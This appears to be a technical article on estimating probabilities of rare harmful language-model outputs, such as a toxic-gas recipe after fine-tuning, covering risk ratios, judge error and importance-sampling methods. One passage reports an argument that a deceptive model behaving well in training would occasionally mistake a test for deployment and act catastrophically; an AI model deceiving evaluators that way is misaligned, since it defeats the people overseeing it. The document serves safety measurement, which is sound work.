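# Estimating the probabilities of rare language model outputs to attribute misbehavior

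## Risk ratios and the limits of counting failures

Chat assistants and software agents run on language models, which are programs that continue a text. These models behave acceptably on nearly every request but occasionally do something their developers trained them to avoid, such as explaining how to make a poison. When a failure follows a change to the model, people want to know how much the change is to blame. One way to answer is to compare the probability of the failure in the current model with its probability in the same model without the change. Both probabilities may be too small to measure by running the model and counting failures, and since 2024 researchers have proposed several other ways to estimate them.

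Take a plain case. A company fine-tunes a chat model (trains it a little further on new data) so that it follows formatting instructions better. A month later the model gives a user a working recipe for a toxic gas. The company still has the old version, and asks how much the fine-tuning raised the chance of such an answer. Let p1, the factual probability, be the probability of the misbehavior with the suspected cause present, here in the fine-tuned model. Let p0, the baseline probability, be the probability of the same misbehavior with the cause absent and everything else held fixed, here in the old version facing the same kind of prompts. The risk ratio is

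RR = p1 / p0

and the fraction of attributable risk is

FAR = 1 − p0 / p1 = 1 − 1 / RR,

the share of the factual probability that the baseline does not account for. If the fine-tuned model gives a recipe on four prompts in a million and the old one on one in a million, the risk ratio is 4 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.75. A change that made no difference has a ratio of 1 and a fraction of 0. A change that made the misbehavior rarer has a ratio below 1 and a negative fraction.

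The risk ratio is easy to estimate for common failures. In the *HyperSafe* (2026) experiments, fine-tuning raised the average rate of harmful responses from 1–5% to 19–31%, so the risk ratio was between about 4 and 31. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) concerns a case close to the company's, in which the language model OLMo 2 complied with harmful requests once the user added a harmless formatting instruction such as a word limit. Removing the training examples that the researchers' method ranked as most responsible cut the harmful behavior by 63%. Treating 0.63 as the fraction of attributable risk gives a risk ratio of about 2.7 for those examples, by simple arithmetic on the published figure. Ten thousand runs of each model estimate the ratio well enough when failure rates are 1% or more, but not when they are thousands of times lower.

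Epidemiologists have long used the same ratio to compare the rate of a disease among people exposed to a suspected cause, such as asbestos, with the rate among everyone else. Climate scientists adopted it from them. *Quantifying the effect of interannual ocean variability* (2016) divides the probability of an extreme event in the world as it is by its probability in a world without human influence on the climate, and notes the parallel with epidemiology and environmental law. *AI for Extreme Event Modeling and Understanding* (2024) calls these the factual and the counterfactual world. Nobody can observe the counterfactual world, so scientists simulate it. Carbon Brief's *The evolving science of extreme weather attribution* describes how they run climate models thousands of times with and without human-caused warming, an approach that goes back to a 2004 study in *Nature*. Sometimes only one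 of the two probabilities is simulated or predicted. In *Validity in machine learning for extreme event attribution* (2025), a study of Californian wildfires, the factual probability comes from a count (380 days of extreme fire growth out of 17,910) and the counterfactual probability comes from machine-learning predictions.

Someone investigating an AI failure has one advantage over a climate scientist. If the old version of the model still exists, anyone with access can run it as the counterfactual. However, the failures may be far rarer than an event that occurs one day in fifty.

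How accurate the risk ratio must be depends on its use. In *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, Hilbert (2026) argues that responsibility in law has traditionally depended on how much a decision raised the risk of a foreseeable kind of harm, with shares of responsibility divided among the actors by a rule and not treated as precise probabilities. His example is compensation for radiation exposure, which is paid once the exposure is as likely as not to have caused the harm. If the fraction of attributable risk is used as that likelihood, the threshold is 0.5, which corresponds to a risk ratio of 2. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of three could then change the outcome when the true ratio is 4, but would hardly matter when it is 400.

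That substitution needs care, because a risk ratio describes a class of events and does not establish what caused any single one. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, relays a common analogy in which someone weights a die so that a six comes up twice as often. A six on the next throw does not prove that the weighting produced it. The same limit applies to a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. Suppose again that the old version fails on one prompt in a million and the new one on four. If the four include the old one, the fine-tuning produced three of the four failures, which matches the fraction of 0.75. If the fine-tuning instead fixed the old failure and created four new ones, it produced all four, but the risk ratio is still 4. For such a model, the fraction of attributable risk is therefore a lower limit on the share of failures that the change produced.

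### Tokens, logits and activations

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A token with a higher logit is more likely to come next. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats this until the answer is complete.

There are two ways to pick. The program can always take the token with the largest logit, which engineers call argmax or greedy decoding. Or it can draw a token at random with probability

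P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. Low temperatures favor the leading token more strongly. At temperature 1, a token whose logit lies 13.8 below the leader's has about a millionth of the leader's probability; at temperature 0.5 it has a millionth of a millionth. By convention, "temperature 0" means always taking the top token.

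The choice determines where the randomness in p1 and p0 comes from. At temperature 0 the same prompt always gives the same answer, so the only randomness is in which prompt arrives, and a probability of failure is undefined until someone specifies the input distribution, the probability distribution of the prompts. At higher temperatures a single fixed prompt can produce a refusal on most runs and a recipe on a few. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's elicitation probability as the probability that this one fixed query produces the behavior.

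Activations are the numbers that each layer of a model computes from the prompt and passes on to the next. The model multiplies its final activations by a fixed matrix to get the logits. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studied small models that turn 512 final activations into 48,262 logits. An output either is a failure or isn't, but activations and logits vary continuously, so they also carry information about how close the model came to a failure.

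### Counting failures

Wu and Hilton write the quantity that they want to estimate as

Pr [C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D.

The probability of a behavior is the probability that a model M, run on a prompt x drawn from the input distribution D, produces an output that counts as the behavior. A check C returns 1 for such outputs. Attributing the behavior to a change in the model requires this probability for both the changed model and the unchanged one.

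Plain sampling, also called naive Monte Carlo, draws n prompts independently, counts the failures and divides by n. The count has a mean of np and a variance of np(1 − p). The standard error of the estimated probability is therefore √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing by p gives the relative standard error:

√((1 − p) / (np)) ≈ 1 / √(np) for small p.

Since np is the expected number of failures, the precision depends almost entirely on how many failures are observed. A relative standard error of 10% requires about 100 failures, or about 100 million runs at p = 10⁻⁶.

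The count will usually be zero. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So n runs without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on p. For example, a million runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about three per million.

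| True probability | Runs for a 10% relative standard error | Clean runs needed for a 95% upper bound at that value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 1 in a million | 100 million | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 100 billion | 3 billion |

Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. By the 3/n rule, zero failures in 1,000 queries only bounds the failure rate at 0.3%. At that rate, a billion queries would produce three million failures. The bound also assumes that the test queries come from the same distribution as the real ones.

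More computing power lets counting measure rarer outputs, but there is still a limit. To get true values for judging their methods, Wu and Hilton ran each of their models on 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, which was feasible because the models had at most four layers. The rarest outputs they kept had a probability of about 10⁻⁹. An event that rare occurs about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so by the formula above, even these reference values have a relative standard error near 50% at the bottom of the range. Wu and Hilton observe that for still rarer outputs the sample mean is almost always zero, so it can't be used to distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. This is a serious problem for a risk ratio because the baseline is the smaller probability whenever the change did harm, and a baseline estimate of zero makes the ratio infinite.

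### Where the estimation problem came from

Researchers first met this obstacle in other kinds of neural network. In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) proposed estimating the probability that a network violates a stated property. Their alternative was to formal verification, which tries to prove that no input in a given set causes a violation. Verification gives only a yes or a no, and it takes too much computation for large networks. Their examples were image classifiers given slightly distorted images and a network that steers an unmanned aircraft away from collisions. Direct sampling needed too many runs, so they adapted splitting, which breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. They wanted an estimate that a manufacturer could compare with an acceptable level of risk before deciding whether to deploy a network.

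In 2024 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, studied the problem for more capable AI systems. Its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant that must never propose something catastrophic, and notes that even billions of samples might not contain one such proposal. The center hoped to estimate the probability of a catastrophic proposal without finding an example, and then to reduce that probability through training. Later that year, Wu and Hilton tested the idea with one arbitrary token in place of the catastrophe. They compared importance sampling, which draws prompts from a distribution in which the event is more common, with extrapolation from activations. In 2025 Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, instead used a small evaluation set to forecast how high elicitation probabilities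 would rise in a much larger deployment.

All of this work aims to predict or prevent future failures. Jones and colleagues want developers to find and patch rare failures before they appear. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) described using the estimates to select models that do not cause the catastrophe. Newer work has the same aim. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, present their method as a way to quantify the risk of rare failures, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes training that makes a model's worst deployment risks easier to forecast. Such estimates were not designed to be used in a risk ratio after a failure.

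One passage in the Alignment Research Center's 2024 post comes close to comparing p1 with p0. It argues that a deceptive model that behaves well during training will occasionally mistake a test for the real world, so it should have a higher probability of catastrophic behavior than a benign model, even if both probabilities are tiny. The post adds that the estimates need not be very accurate to distinguish the two models, because deliberate catastrophes should be far more frequent than accidental ones. If so, a crude estimate could be enough for some attributions. It would be of little use for a fine-tuning run that only doubled a small risk.

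### Attributing AI failures

As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no published risk ratio or fraction of attributable risk for a rare AI failure, but work on "failure attribution" is scattered, so one could exist. Much of that work examines a single failed run. *CausalFlow* (2026) treats a step of an AI agent's run as responsible if replacing the step and rerunning what follows turns the failure into a success. It tries several replacements and gives the step a score of 1 whether one of them works or all of them do. The score therefore identifies a possible repair but doesn't measure how likely the failure was.

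Other methods divide blame among parts of a system. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) scores earlier actions by their relative contribution to a later risk, and *SETA* (2026) gives the modules of a compound system weights that add up to 1. Fractions of attributable risk can add up to more than 1. If a failure needs both a bad prompt and a faulty tool, removing either one brings the probability of failure to zero, so each cause has a fraction of 1.

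*CARE* (2026), which studies customer-service agents, comes closer in design. Its procedure replays a failure while varying the model, the instructions and the tools independently, because a change that coincided with a failure may not have caused it. Repeating the replay many times with and without one change would estimate p1 and p0 for that situation by plain sampling.

*Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) presents the most similar method. It estimates, without retraining the model, how the model's behavior would have differed if the updates from one training stage had not occurred. The score is the difference in performance between the actual and the counterfactual model. One performance measure the paper mentions is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a given text. With that measure, the score is the logarithm of a ratio of two probabilities,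 so its exponential would estimate a risk ratio for that exact text. The company with the toxic-gas recipe would need more, because p1 and p0 have to cover all the possible wordings of the recipe and all the prompts it could answer.

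## Defining the event and the two probabilities

The company with the toxic-gas recipe must make five choices before estimating p1 or p0: which outputs count as the misbehavior, which judge decides whether an output counts, which prompts the model receives, how the program picks tokens, and which two versions of the model to compare. The first four choices must be the same for both probabilities. The two versions may differ only in the suspected cause, or the risk ratio will also include the effects of other differences.

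"Gives a recipe for a toxic gas" could describe several events. For chlorine gas, Jones and colleagues used three: the model writes one particular sentence containing the recipe, it names the key ingredient when given the start of that sentence, or it mentions the ingredient anywhere in a freely sampled answer. The second event is more probable than the first, but it only matters if an attacker can write the start of the model's answer. The third is closest to the real concern, but it also includes answers that only warn people about the ingredient.

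Partial answers also make the event hard to define. Labelers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted a response as harmful if it complied only in part, or if the model tried to comply but gave instructions that would not work. The company is worried about a working recipe, so it would need a narrower event. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two raters labeled 240 responses, with hard cases deliberately overrepresented. After they settled their disagreements, only 132 responses had a clear label of safe or harmful.

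The judge can be a simple rule (such as a word search), a person, or another language model. Its cut-off is part of the event's definition. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) used a judge that gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and counted scores of 0.75 or higher as harmful. The definition also needs a rule for missing verdicts. The judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7, returned an empty label for 5% of 6,920 responses, and the researchers treated these as "false". If an event's true rate is one in a million, a rule that covers 5% of the data could affect the estimate more than the event itself does.

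The input distribution needs to be defined just as carefully, because small changes in wording can matter more than a change of model. Angell and colleagues had the chatbot Grok-3 rephrase each of 309 harmful queries 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a query asking for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would respond harmfully with probability 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to the original wording and 0.28 to the worst of the 25 rewordings. If an evaluator tested the old model on the original and the new model on that rewording, the risk ratio could be about two million even if the two models were identical.

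Decoding settings can mislead in the same way. When Angell and colleagues always took the top token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 queries. When they drew 10,000 answers per query at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Qwen2.5-7B matched it at 1.6% under the first setting but reached only 63.9% under the second, so how the two models compare also depends on the decoding settings.

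The suspected cause can be something other than a training change. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tests stored memories as the cause by comparing the same agent's answers with and without them. If the company rewrote the chatbot's standing instructions in the same month as the fine-tuning, it should estimate p0 by running the old model with the new instructions. Otherwise the ratio measures both changes together.

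### What the methods estimate

Researchers have used the term "rare-event probability" for several different quantities. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) sort the methods by whether the randomness comes from the prompts or from the model's answers. They hold the prompt fixed, as do Angell and colleagues. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) also studies rare answers, but identifies them by a numerical score, such as how hard the text is to read. In the table, D is the input distribution and p(x) is the elicitation probability of query x.

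| Quantity | What varies at random | Formula | Estimated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that a deterministic model emits target token t | The prompt | Pr[M(x) = t], x drawn from D | Wu and Hilton; Parulekar and Liu |
| Probability that the answer to one fixed prompt is a failure | The answer | p(x) | Angell and colleagues; Yang and colleagues; *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* |
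| Share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold τ | The prompt | Pr[p(x) > τ], x drawn from D | Jones and colleagues |
| Chance of at least one failure in n queries | The answers, and the prompts if these are not fixed | 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)) | Jones and colleagues |

The company mainly wants the average of p(x) over its users' prompts, which is the probability that a random query produces a failure. If the model always takes the top token, p(x) is either 0 or 1, and this average equals the first quantity in the table, with the company's event in place of the token. Otherwise, someone has to estimate p(x) for many prompts and average the results.

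A risk ratio makes sense when both probabilities come from the same row of the table, with the same prompts, threshold and number of queries. Suppose that one query in 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 0.02 and the rest have a probability of zero. The average probability per query is then 2 × 10⁻⁵, the share of queries above a threshold of 0.01 is 10⁻³, and the chance of at least one failure in 100,000 queries is about 0.86. All three numbers describe the same model, so dividing the threshold share by the average would give a risk ratio of 50 even if the change being studied had no effect.

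Even two numbers from the same row may not measure what someone wants to know. If a change doubles the elicitation probability of those risky queries from 0.02 to 0.04, the average doubles. The share of queries with a probability above 0.01 stays the same, so the ratio of its new value to its old one is 1. The share above 0.03 rises from zero to 10⁻³, so its ratio is infinite.

A ratio for one fixed prompt applies only to that prompt. To get the ratio for the whole distribution, each model's failure probability has to be averaged over prompts before dividing, because averaging the per-prompt ratios gives a different result. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On one, fine-tuning raises the probability of failure from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴, a ratio of 10,000. On the other, the probability is 10⁻³ before and after. The mean of the two ratios is about 5,000, but the fine-tuned model fails only 1.1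 times as often as the old one overall.

### From one query to a whole deployment

If each of n independent queries fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure is

Pₙ = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e⁻ⁿᵖ.

For small np this is close to np, so multiplying the number of queries by ten multiplies both chances by ten and leaves the risk ratio alone. But a chance can't exceed 1. As n grows, the larger chance stops rising while the smaller one catches up. With p1 = 10⁻⁵ and p0 = 10⁻⁷ per query, the results are:

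| Queries | Chance with the cause | Chance without it | Risk ratio | Fraction of attributable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.0000001 | 100 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.00995 | 0.0001 | 99.5 | 0.99 |
| 1 million | 0.99995 | 0.095 | 10.5 | 0.905 |
| 10 million | more than 0.99999 | 0.632 | 1.58 | 0.37 |
| 100 million | more than 0.99999 | 0.99995 | 1.00005 | 0.00005 |

The model does not change from row to row. With 10 million queries, the ratio falls below 2, which corresponds to "as likely as not" in the radiation example, even though the change multiplied the risk of each query by 100.

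Both ratios are correct, but they have different uses. The company should use the per-query ratio to find what share of its harmful answers the fine-tuning accounts for. This ratio also equals the ratio of the expected numbers of failures (10 against 0.1 in a million queries). To find out whether at least one such answer would probably have appeared that month anyway, the company should use the per-deployment ratio and state the number of queries. With a busy chatbot, one may well have appeared anyway, but that is little evidence of how much harm the fine-tuning did.

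The expected number of harmful outputs is easy to confuse with the probability of at least one. Angell and colleagues give the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million probability of a harmful output, which produces one harmful output a day on average. Their footnote also puts the probability of at least one at about 1, but it is about 0.63, because the approximation they use works only when the expected number is small.

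The formula p = 1 − (1 − Pₙ)^(1/n) converts the probability for a deployment of n queries back to the probability for a single query, but it is of little use when Pₙ is close to 1, because a tiny error in Pₙ then causes a large error in p. The formulas also require queries to be independent, which they aren't when agents share messages or copy each other's work.

### Judge error

Wu and Hilton's event, a particular token coming out on top, needs no judgment. For a harmful answer, a judge can miss real failures and can flag harmless outputs. Let s be the share of real failures that the judge flags, and let f be its false positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags. The formula that Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use to adjust a safety threshold for judge error also gives the measured rate m for a true rate p:

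m = f + (s − f) p.

Missed events have little effect on a risk ratio if the judge misses the same share in both versions. When f is zero, the measured ratio is s·p1 / (s·p0), and s cancels. False positives add f to both rates, so f doesn't cancel.

Suppose that p1 is 10⁻³ and p0 is 10⁻⁷, so the true ratio is 10,000, and that the judge catches every failure but also flags one in 10,000 harmless outputs. The measured rates are then about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and 1.001 × 10⁻⁴, which gives a ratio of about 11. The fraction of attributable risk drops from 0.9999 to 0.91. Almost all of the old model's measured baseline is judge error. More runs would not fix this, because the expected baseline cannot be lower than the judge's false positive rate.

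A false positive rate of one in 10,000 would be very good by current standards. Three papers compare language-model judges with human labels and give enough data to calculate both error rates: *SARSteer* (2025), on models that take audio input; *Remembering More, Risking More*; and *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), on how a request's language and framing in time affect safety.

| Comparison | Harmless outputs flagged | Harmful outputs missed |
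|---|---|---|
| *SARSteer* | 43 of 314 (13.7%) | 3 of 186 (1.6%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, without memory | 35 of 772 (4.5%) | 4 of 83 (4.8%) |
| *Remembering More, Risking More*, with memory | 112 of 678 (16.5%) | 2 of 177 (1.1%) |
| *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* | about 13% | about 13% |

The rates in the last row are reconstructed because the paper reports false positives (3.7%) and false negatives (9.6%) as shares of all 270 responses rather than of the harmless and harmful ones separately. With a false positive rate of 4.5%, the lowest in the table, the measured ratio in the example above would be 1.02 instead of 10,000.

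Ordinary traffic may be easier to judge than these samples, since most refusals are obvious, but a few hundred outputs are too few to establish that. By the 3/n rule, 300 harmless outputs with no false alarms only show that the false positive rate is below about 1%. Some judges also miss violations more often than they raise false alarms. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which tests models on human rights, the judge Fanar missed about 20 violations for every compliant response it wrongly flagged in one setting, while another judge made more false alarms than misses.

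*A Coin Flip for Safety* is the most worrying for this subject because it concerns the StrongREJECT judge, which Angell and colleagues also used. People checked 6,642 outputs that the judge had flagged, most of them produced by attacks on the models, and found 5,205 harmless, so about four in five flags were false. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmless and harmful, but its description of the ratings fits the counts.) These counts don't give a false positive rate, because nobody counted the harmless outputs that the judge didn't flag. The share of false flags might also be lower for queries without attacks.

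### Correcting the measured rates

If s and f are known, the true rate is p = (m − f) / (s − f). Epidemiologists have used this correction since 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language-model judges. It works for common failures, but for the baseline in the example it means subtracting 1 × 10⁻⁴ from 1.001 × 10⁻⁴. People would have to label about ten billion harmless outputs to estimate f with a standard error as small as p0. With less data, the difference can easily be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a judge with a false positive rate of 3.2% and sets the result to zero whenever the measured rate is lower than that. Setting a baseline to zero makes the ratio infinite again.

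The correction also goes wrong if the judge's errors differ between the two versions and the company measures them on only one. The memory study shows that a change can affect the judge as well as the model. People checked 855 pairs of answers and found 83 unsafe answers without memory and 177 with it, a ratio of 2.1. The judge flagged 114 and 287, a ratio of 2.5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case from a comparison of two models' accuracy on biology questions. Reusing the judge's error rates from one model for the other gave a confident answer in the wrong direction. It is safer to measure s and f separately for the fine-tuned model and the old one.

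Checking every flagged output by hand removes the floor if the reviewers make almost no mistakes, but it is a lot of work. When p0 is 10⁻⁷, estimating it to within 10% takes about a billion runs, which would produce about 100 real failures and 100,000 false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly confirmed one false alarm in 1,000 would double the estimate.

Checking the judge's flags by hand also doesn't recover the failures it never flagged. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of customer-facing agents, the judge flagged nothing in a batch where people found 23 defects. Misses still cancel out of the ratio if the judge catches the same share of failures in both versions, but a fine-tuning run that changes how a model writes may also change the share the judge catches. If the judge catches 90% of the new model's recipes and only 30% of the old one's, the ratio comes out three times too high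 even after people have checked every flag. To measure those shares, the company needs known failures from both versions, and it lacks them for the old one.

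## Importance sampling over inputs

An event such as one token having the largest logit can be detected without a judge, but it can still be too rare to estimate by counting how often it occurs in samples. Importance sampling draws prompts from a proposal distribution in which the event is more common, then corrects for the difference between that distribution and the original one.

Write D(x) for the probability of prompt x under the input distribution and Q(x) for its probability under the proposal distribution. Let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't. The probability of failure is

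Pr[failure] = Σₓ D(x) F(x) = Σₓ Q(x) · [D(x) / Q(x)] · F(x).

The middle expression is the average of F over prompts from the input distribution D. The right-hand expression has the same value but averages over prompts from the proposal distribution Q, with each failure multiplied by its importance weight, w(x) = D(x) / Q(x). An evaluator draws n prompts from Q, runs the model on them, adds up the weights of the failures and divides by n. Over many repetitions, these estimates average out to the true probability, as long as Q gives some probability to every prompt that can occur under D and cause a failure. The choice of Q affects how much a single estimate is likely to differ from the true probability.

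### A toy case

Suppose a model produces the target output only if three positions in the prompt each hold a particular trigger token. If the positions are independent and each trigger has probability 0.01, the output has probability 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶. A proposal that raises the probability of each trigger to 0.5 puts all three in one prompt in eight, and each of these prompts has weight (0.01 / 0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁶. Multiplying 1/8 by 8 × 10⁻⁶ gives 10⁻⁶ again.

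A thousand prompts from this proposal contain about 125 hits. All the hits have the same weight, so the relative standard error is the same as for counting an event with a probability of 1/8:

√(0.875 / (1,000 × 0.125)) ≈ 8%.

Plain sampling needs about 143 million prompts to reach the same accuracy.

A proposal that put all three triggers in every prompt would do even better here. Every prompt would be a hit with a weight of 10⁻⁶, so one run would give the exact answer. But this only works if we already know every way the output can arise.

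Suppose there is a second, equally likely route to the output, through triggers at three other positions. The true probability is then 2 × 10⁻⁶. The proposal samples those three positions from the original distribution, so only one prompt in a million takes the second route. A sample of 1,000 prompts will almost certainly miss it and give an estimate of about 10⁻⁶, half the true value. The standard error calculated from the sample is still 8%, so the evaluator has no sign that the estimate is wrong. The estimates are correct on average, but only because about one sample in 8,000 contains a second-route prompt with a weight of 7.8, which makes that estimate nearly 4,000 times too high.

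This kind of miss is a particular problem for attribution. If a fine-tuning run created the second route, the true risk ratio is 2 and the fraction of attributable risk is 0.5. An evaluator who used this proposal for both versions of the model would get a ratio of about 1 and conclude that the fine-tuning made no difference. Someone who knew about both routes could draw half the prompts from a proposal for each route, which would bring the error back to about 8%.

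A proposal can also change too much. Suppose it raises the three triggers correctly, but in each of ten irrelevant positions it also raises some token from 0.01 to 0.5. Each irrelevant position then multiplies a prompt's weight by either 0.02 or 1.98, with equal chances. The long-run average is still correct, but the weights vary so much that 1,000 prompts give a relative standard error of about 260%. Reducing the error to 8% again takes nearly a million prompts. With 1,000 prompts, the estimate is also usually less than half the true value, because most of the average comes from the few hits that contain none of the ten irrelevant tokens, and nearly nine in ten sets of 1,000 prompts include no such hit. Longer prompts have more irrelevant positions where the proposal can make this mistake.

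### Finding the triggers with gradients

An evaluator of a real model doesn't have a list of triggers. Wu and Hilton proposed two ways to find them, both of which use the gradient of the target token's logit. Wu's undergraduate thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), gives both algorithms in full. The gradient estimates how much the target's logit would change if a different token were in a given position. One backward pass through the model gives this estimate for every position and every token in the vocabulary, whereas trying the replacements one at a time would take more than a million runs for a 30-token prompt. The estimate is a linear approximation and can be inaccurate when tokens interact.

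Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) gives each position its own altered distribution:

Qᵢ(v) ∝ Dᵢ(v) · exp(sᵢ(v) / λ).

Here Dᵢ(v) is the original probability of token v in position i, and the score sᵢ(v) is the token's average gradient in that position. The setting λ controls how strongly the scores change the probabilities. Wu calls λ a temperature, but it is separate from the model's sampling temperature, which is zero throughout. Raising a trigger's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, as in the toy case, requires its score to exceed the other tokens' scores by about 4.6λ.

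The scores are averages over prompts from the proposal, and the proposal depends on the scores, so ITGIS has to improve them together:

1. Set all scores to zero, which makes the proposal equal to the input distribution.
2. Draw a batch of prompts from the current proposal and run the model forward and backward on each.
3. Add up the weights of the prompts that produced the target, divide by the batch size and store the result as one estimate.
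4. Average the batch's gradients and combine them with those of earlier batches, so that each batch counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it.
5. Calculate a new proposal from the updated scores and return to step 2.

The final answer is the average of the stored estimates. The early batches are close to plain sampling and nearly always contribute zero, which usually pulls the average down a little.

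ITGIS still treats the positions as independent. Wu gives the example of a target whose logit is high only when the last two tokens of the prompt are the same. ITGIS could favor one repeated pair by raising the probability of the same token in both positions, but it cannot favor all repeated pairs at once.

Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) removes this restriction by scoring whole prompts. Its proposal is

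Q(x) = D(x) · exp(Mₜ(x) / λ) / Z,

where Mₜ(x) is the target's logit on prompt x and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating Z exactly would mean running the model on every possible prompt. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm avoids this with a random walk from prompt to prompt. In the long run the walk reaches each prompt as often as Q requires, and each step uses only a ratio of two probabilities, in which Z cancels:

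1. Draw a starting prompt x from the input distribution.
2. Choose a position at random and calculate the gradient there.
3. Draw a replacement token for that position from its original distribution, tilted toward tokens with a high gradient. Call the new prompt x′.
4. Run the model on x′ and calculate r = [Q(x′) φ(x | x′)] / [Q(x) φ(x′ | x)], where φ(x′ | x) is the probability of suggesting x′ when the walk is at x.
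5. Move to x′ with probability r, or with certainty if r is above 1. Otherwise stay at x.
6. Discard an initial stretch of the walk, then record the current prompt after every step, including repeats.

The importance weight of a recorded prompt is Z · exp(−Mₜ(x) / λ), so the method needs Z after all. It estimates Z from the same recorded prompts, using the fact that exp(−Mₜ(x) / λ) averages 1/Z under the proposal. Substituting this into the importance sampling formula gives

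estimate = (sum of exp(−Mₜ(x) / λ) over the hits) / (sum of exp(−Mₜ(x) / λ) over all recorded prompts).

Anyone implementing the method should use this weight or the formula in the thesis's text, because the thesis's pseudocode has the weight upside down.

MHIS can go wrong in two ways. If the walk never reaches a prompt that produces the target, the estimate is zero. If the walk spends too little time on prompts with low target logits, the sum in the formula's denominator is too small and the estimate is too high. Those prompts make up nearly all of the input distribution, but the proposal rarely samples them. Wu found that how Z is estimated matters little in practice, because most of the error comes from other steps.

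The walk also changes only one token at a time. In the toy case with two routes, it would have to move between them through prompts that contain neither complete set of triggers. Those prompts have lower target logits, so the walk could easily spend a whole run on one route. Because neighboring prompts are nearly identical, a thousand steps also give much less information than a thousand independent prompts.

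### The 2024 test

Wu and Hilton published the first test of these methods in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR 2025. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers. The Alignment Research Center's post *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes the study's single-token events as a deliberately simple setting for comparing methods.

The researchers wrote eight input distributions. The prompts are 21 to 34 tokens long, and few look like anything a person would write. One distribution produces random hexadecimal strings, another produces sequences of Python tokens that always end in a colon, and others produce jumbled English or Spanish. Another takes a template that begins "A for ... R for ..." and fills the gaps with random words starting with those letters. The tokens are independent in every distribution, so D(x) is the product of the token probabilities.

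For each model and distribution, Wu and Hilton randomly chose 256 target tokens whose reference probabilities, estimated from their 2³² plain samples, were between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could use about 2¹⁶ (65,536) model calls to estimate one token's probability. With that budget, plain sampling would produce an average of 0.66 hits for a token with probability 10⁻⁵, and only about one run in 15,000 would produce any hits for a token with probability 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for a final test, which gave similar results.

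They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss. For a true probability p and an estimate p̂, it is

L = p / p̂ − ln(p / p̂) − 1.

An exact estimate has a loss of zero. The loss depends only on the ratio of p to p̂, so a tenfold error gives the same loss at 10⁻⁹ as at 10⁻⁵. Underestimates give a higher loss than overestimates by the same factor.

| Loss of a single estimate | If too low, by a factor of | If too high, by a factor of |
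|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 2 | about 2.5 |
| 1.5 | about 4 | about 11 |
| 2.55 | about 5 | about 34 |
| 6.7 | 10 | about 2,200 |

The average losses over the eight distributions were:

| Model | ITGIS | MHIS |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 1.92 | 1.48 |

For comparison, Wu and Hilton scored the best constant guess, a single number used for every target in a distribution. Its loss was about 2.5 to 2.6. The constant that minimizes this loss is the average of the true probabilities. If the targets were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, that average would be about 10⁻⁶ and its average loss would be 2.4, so the published figure is about what one would expect from knowing only the range. Importance sampling's loss was lower than the constant guess's by between a quarter and a little under half.

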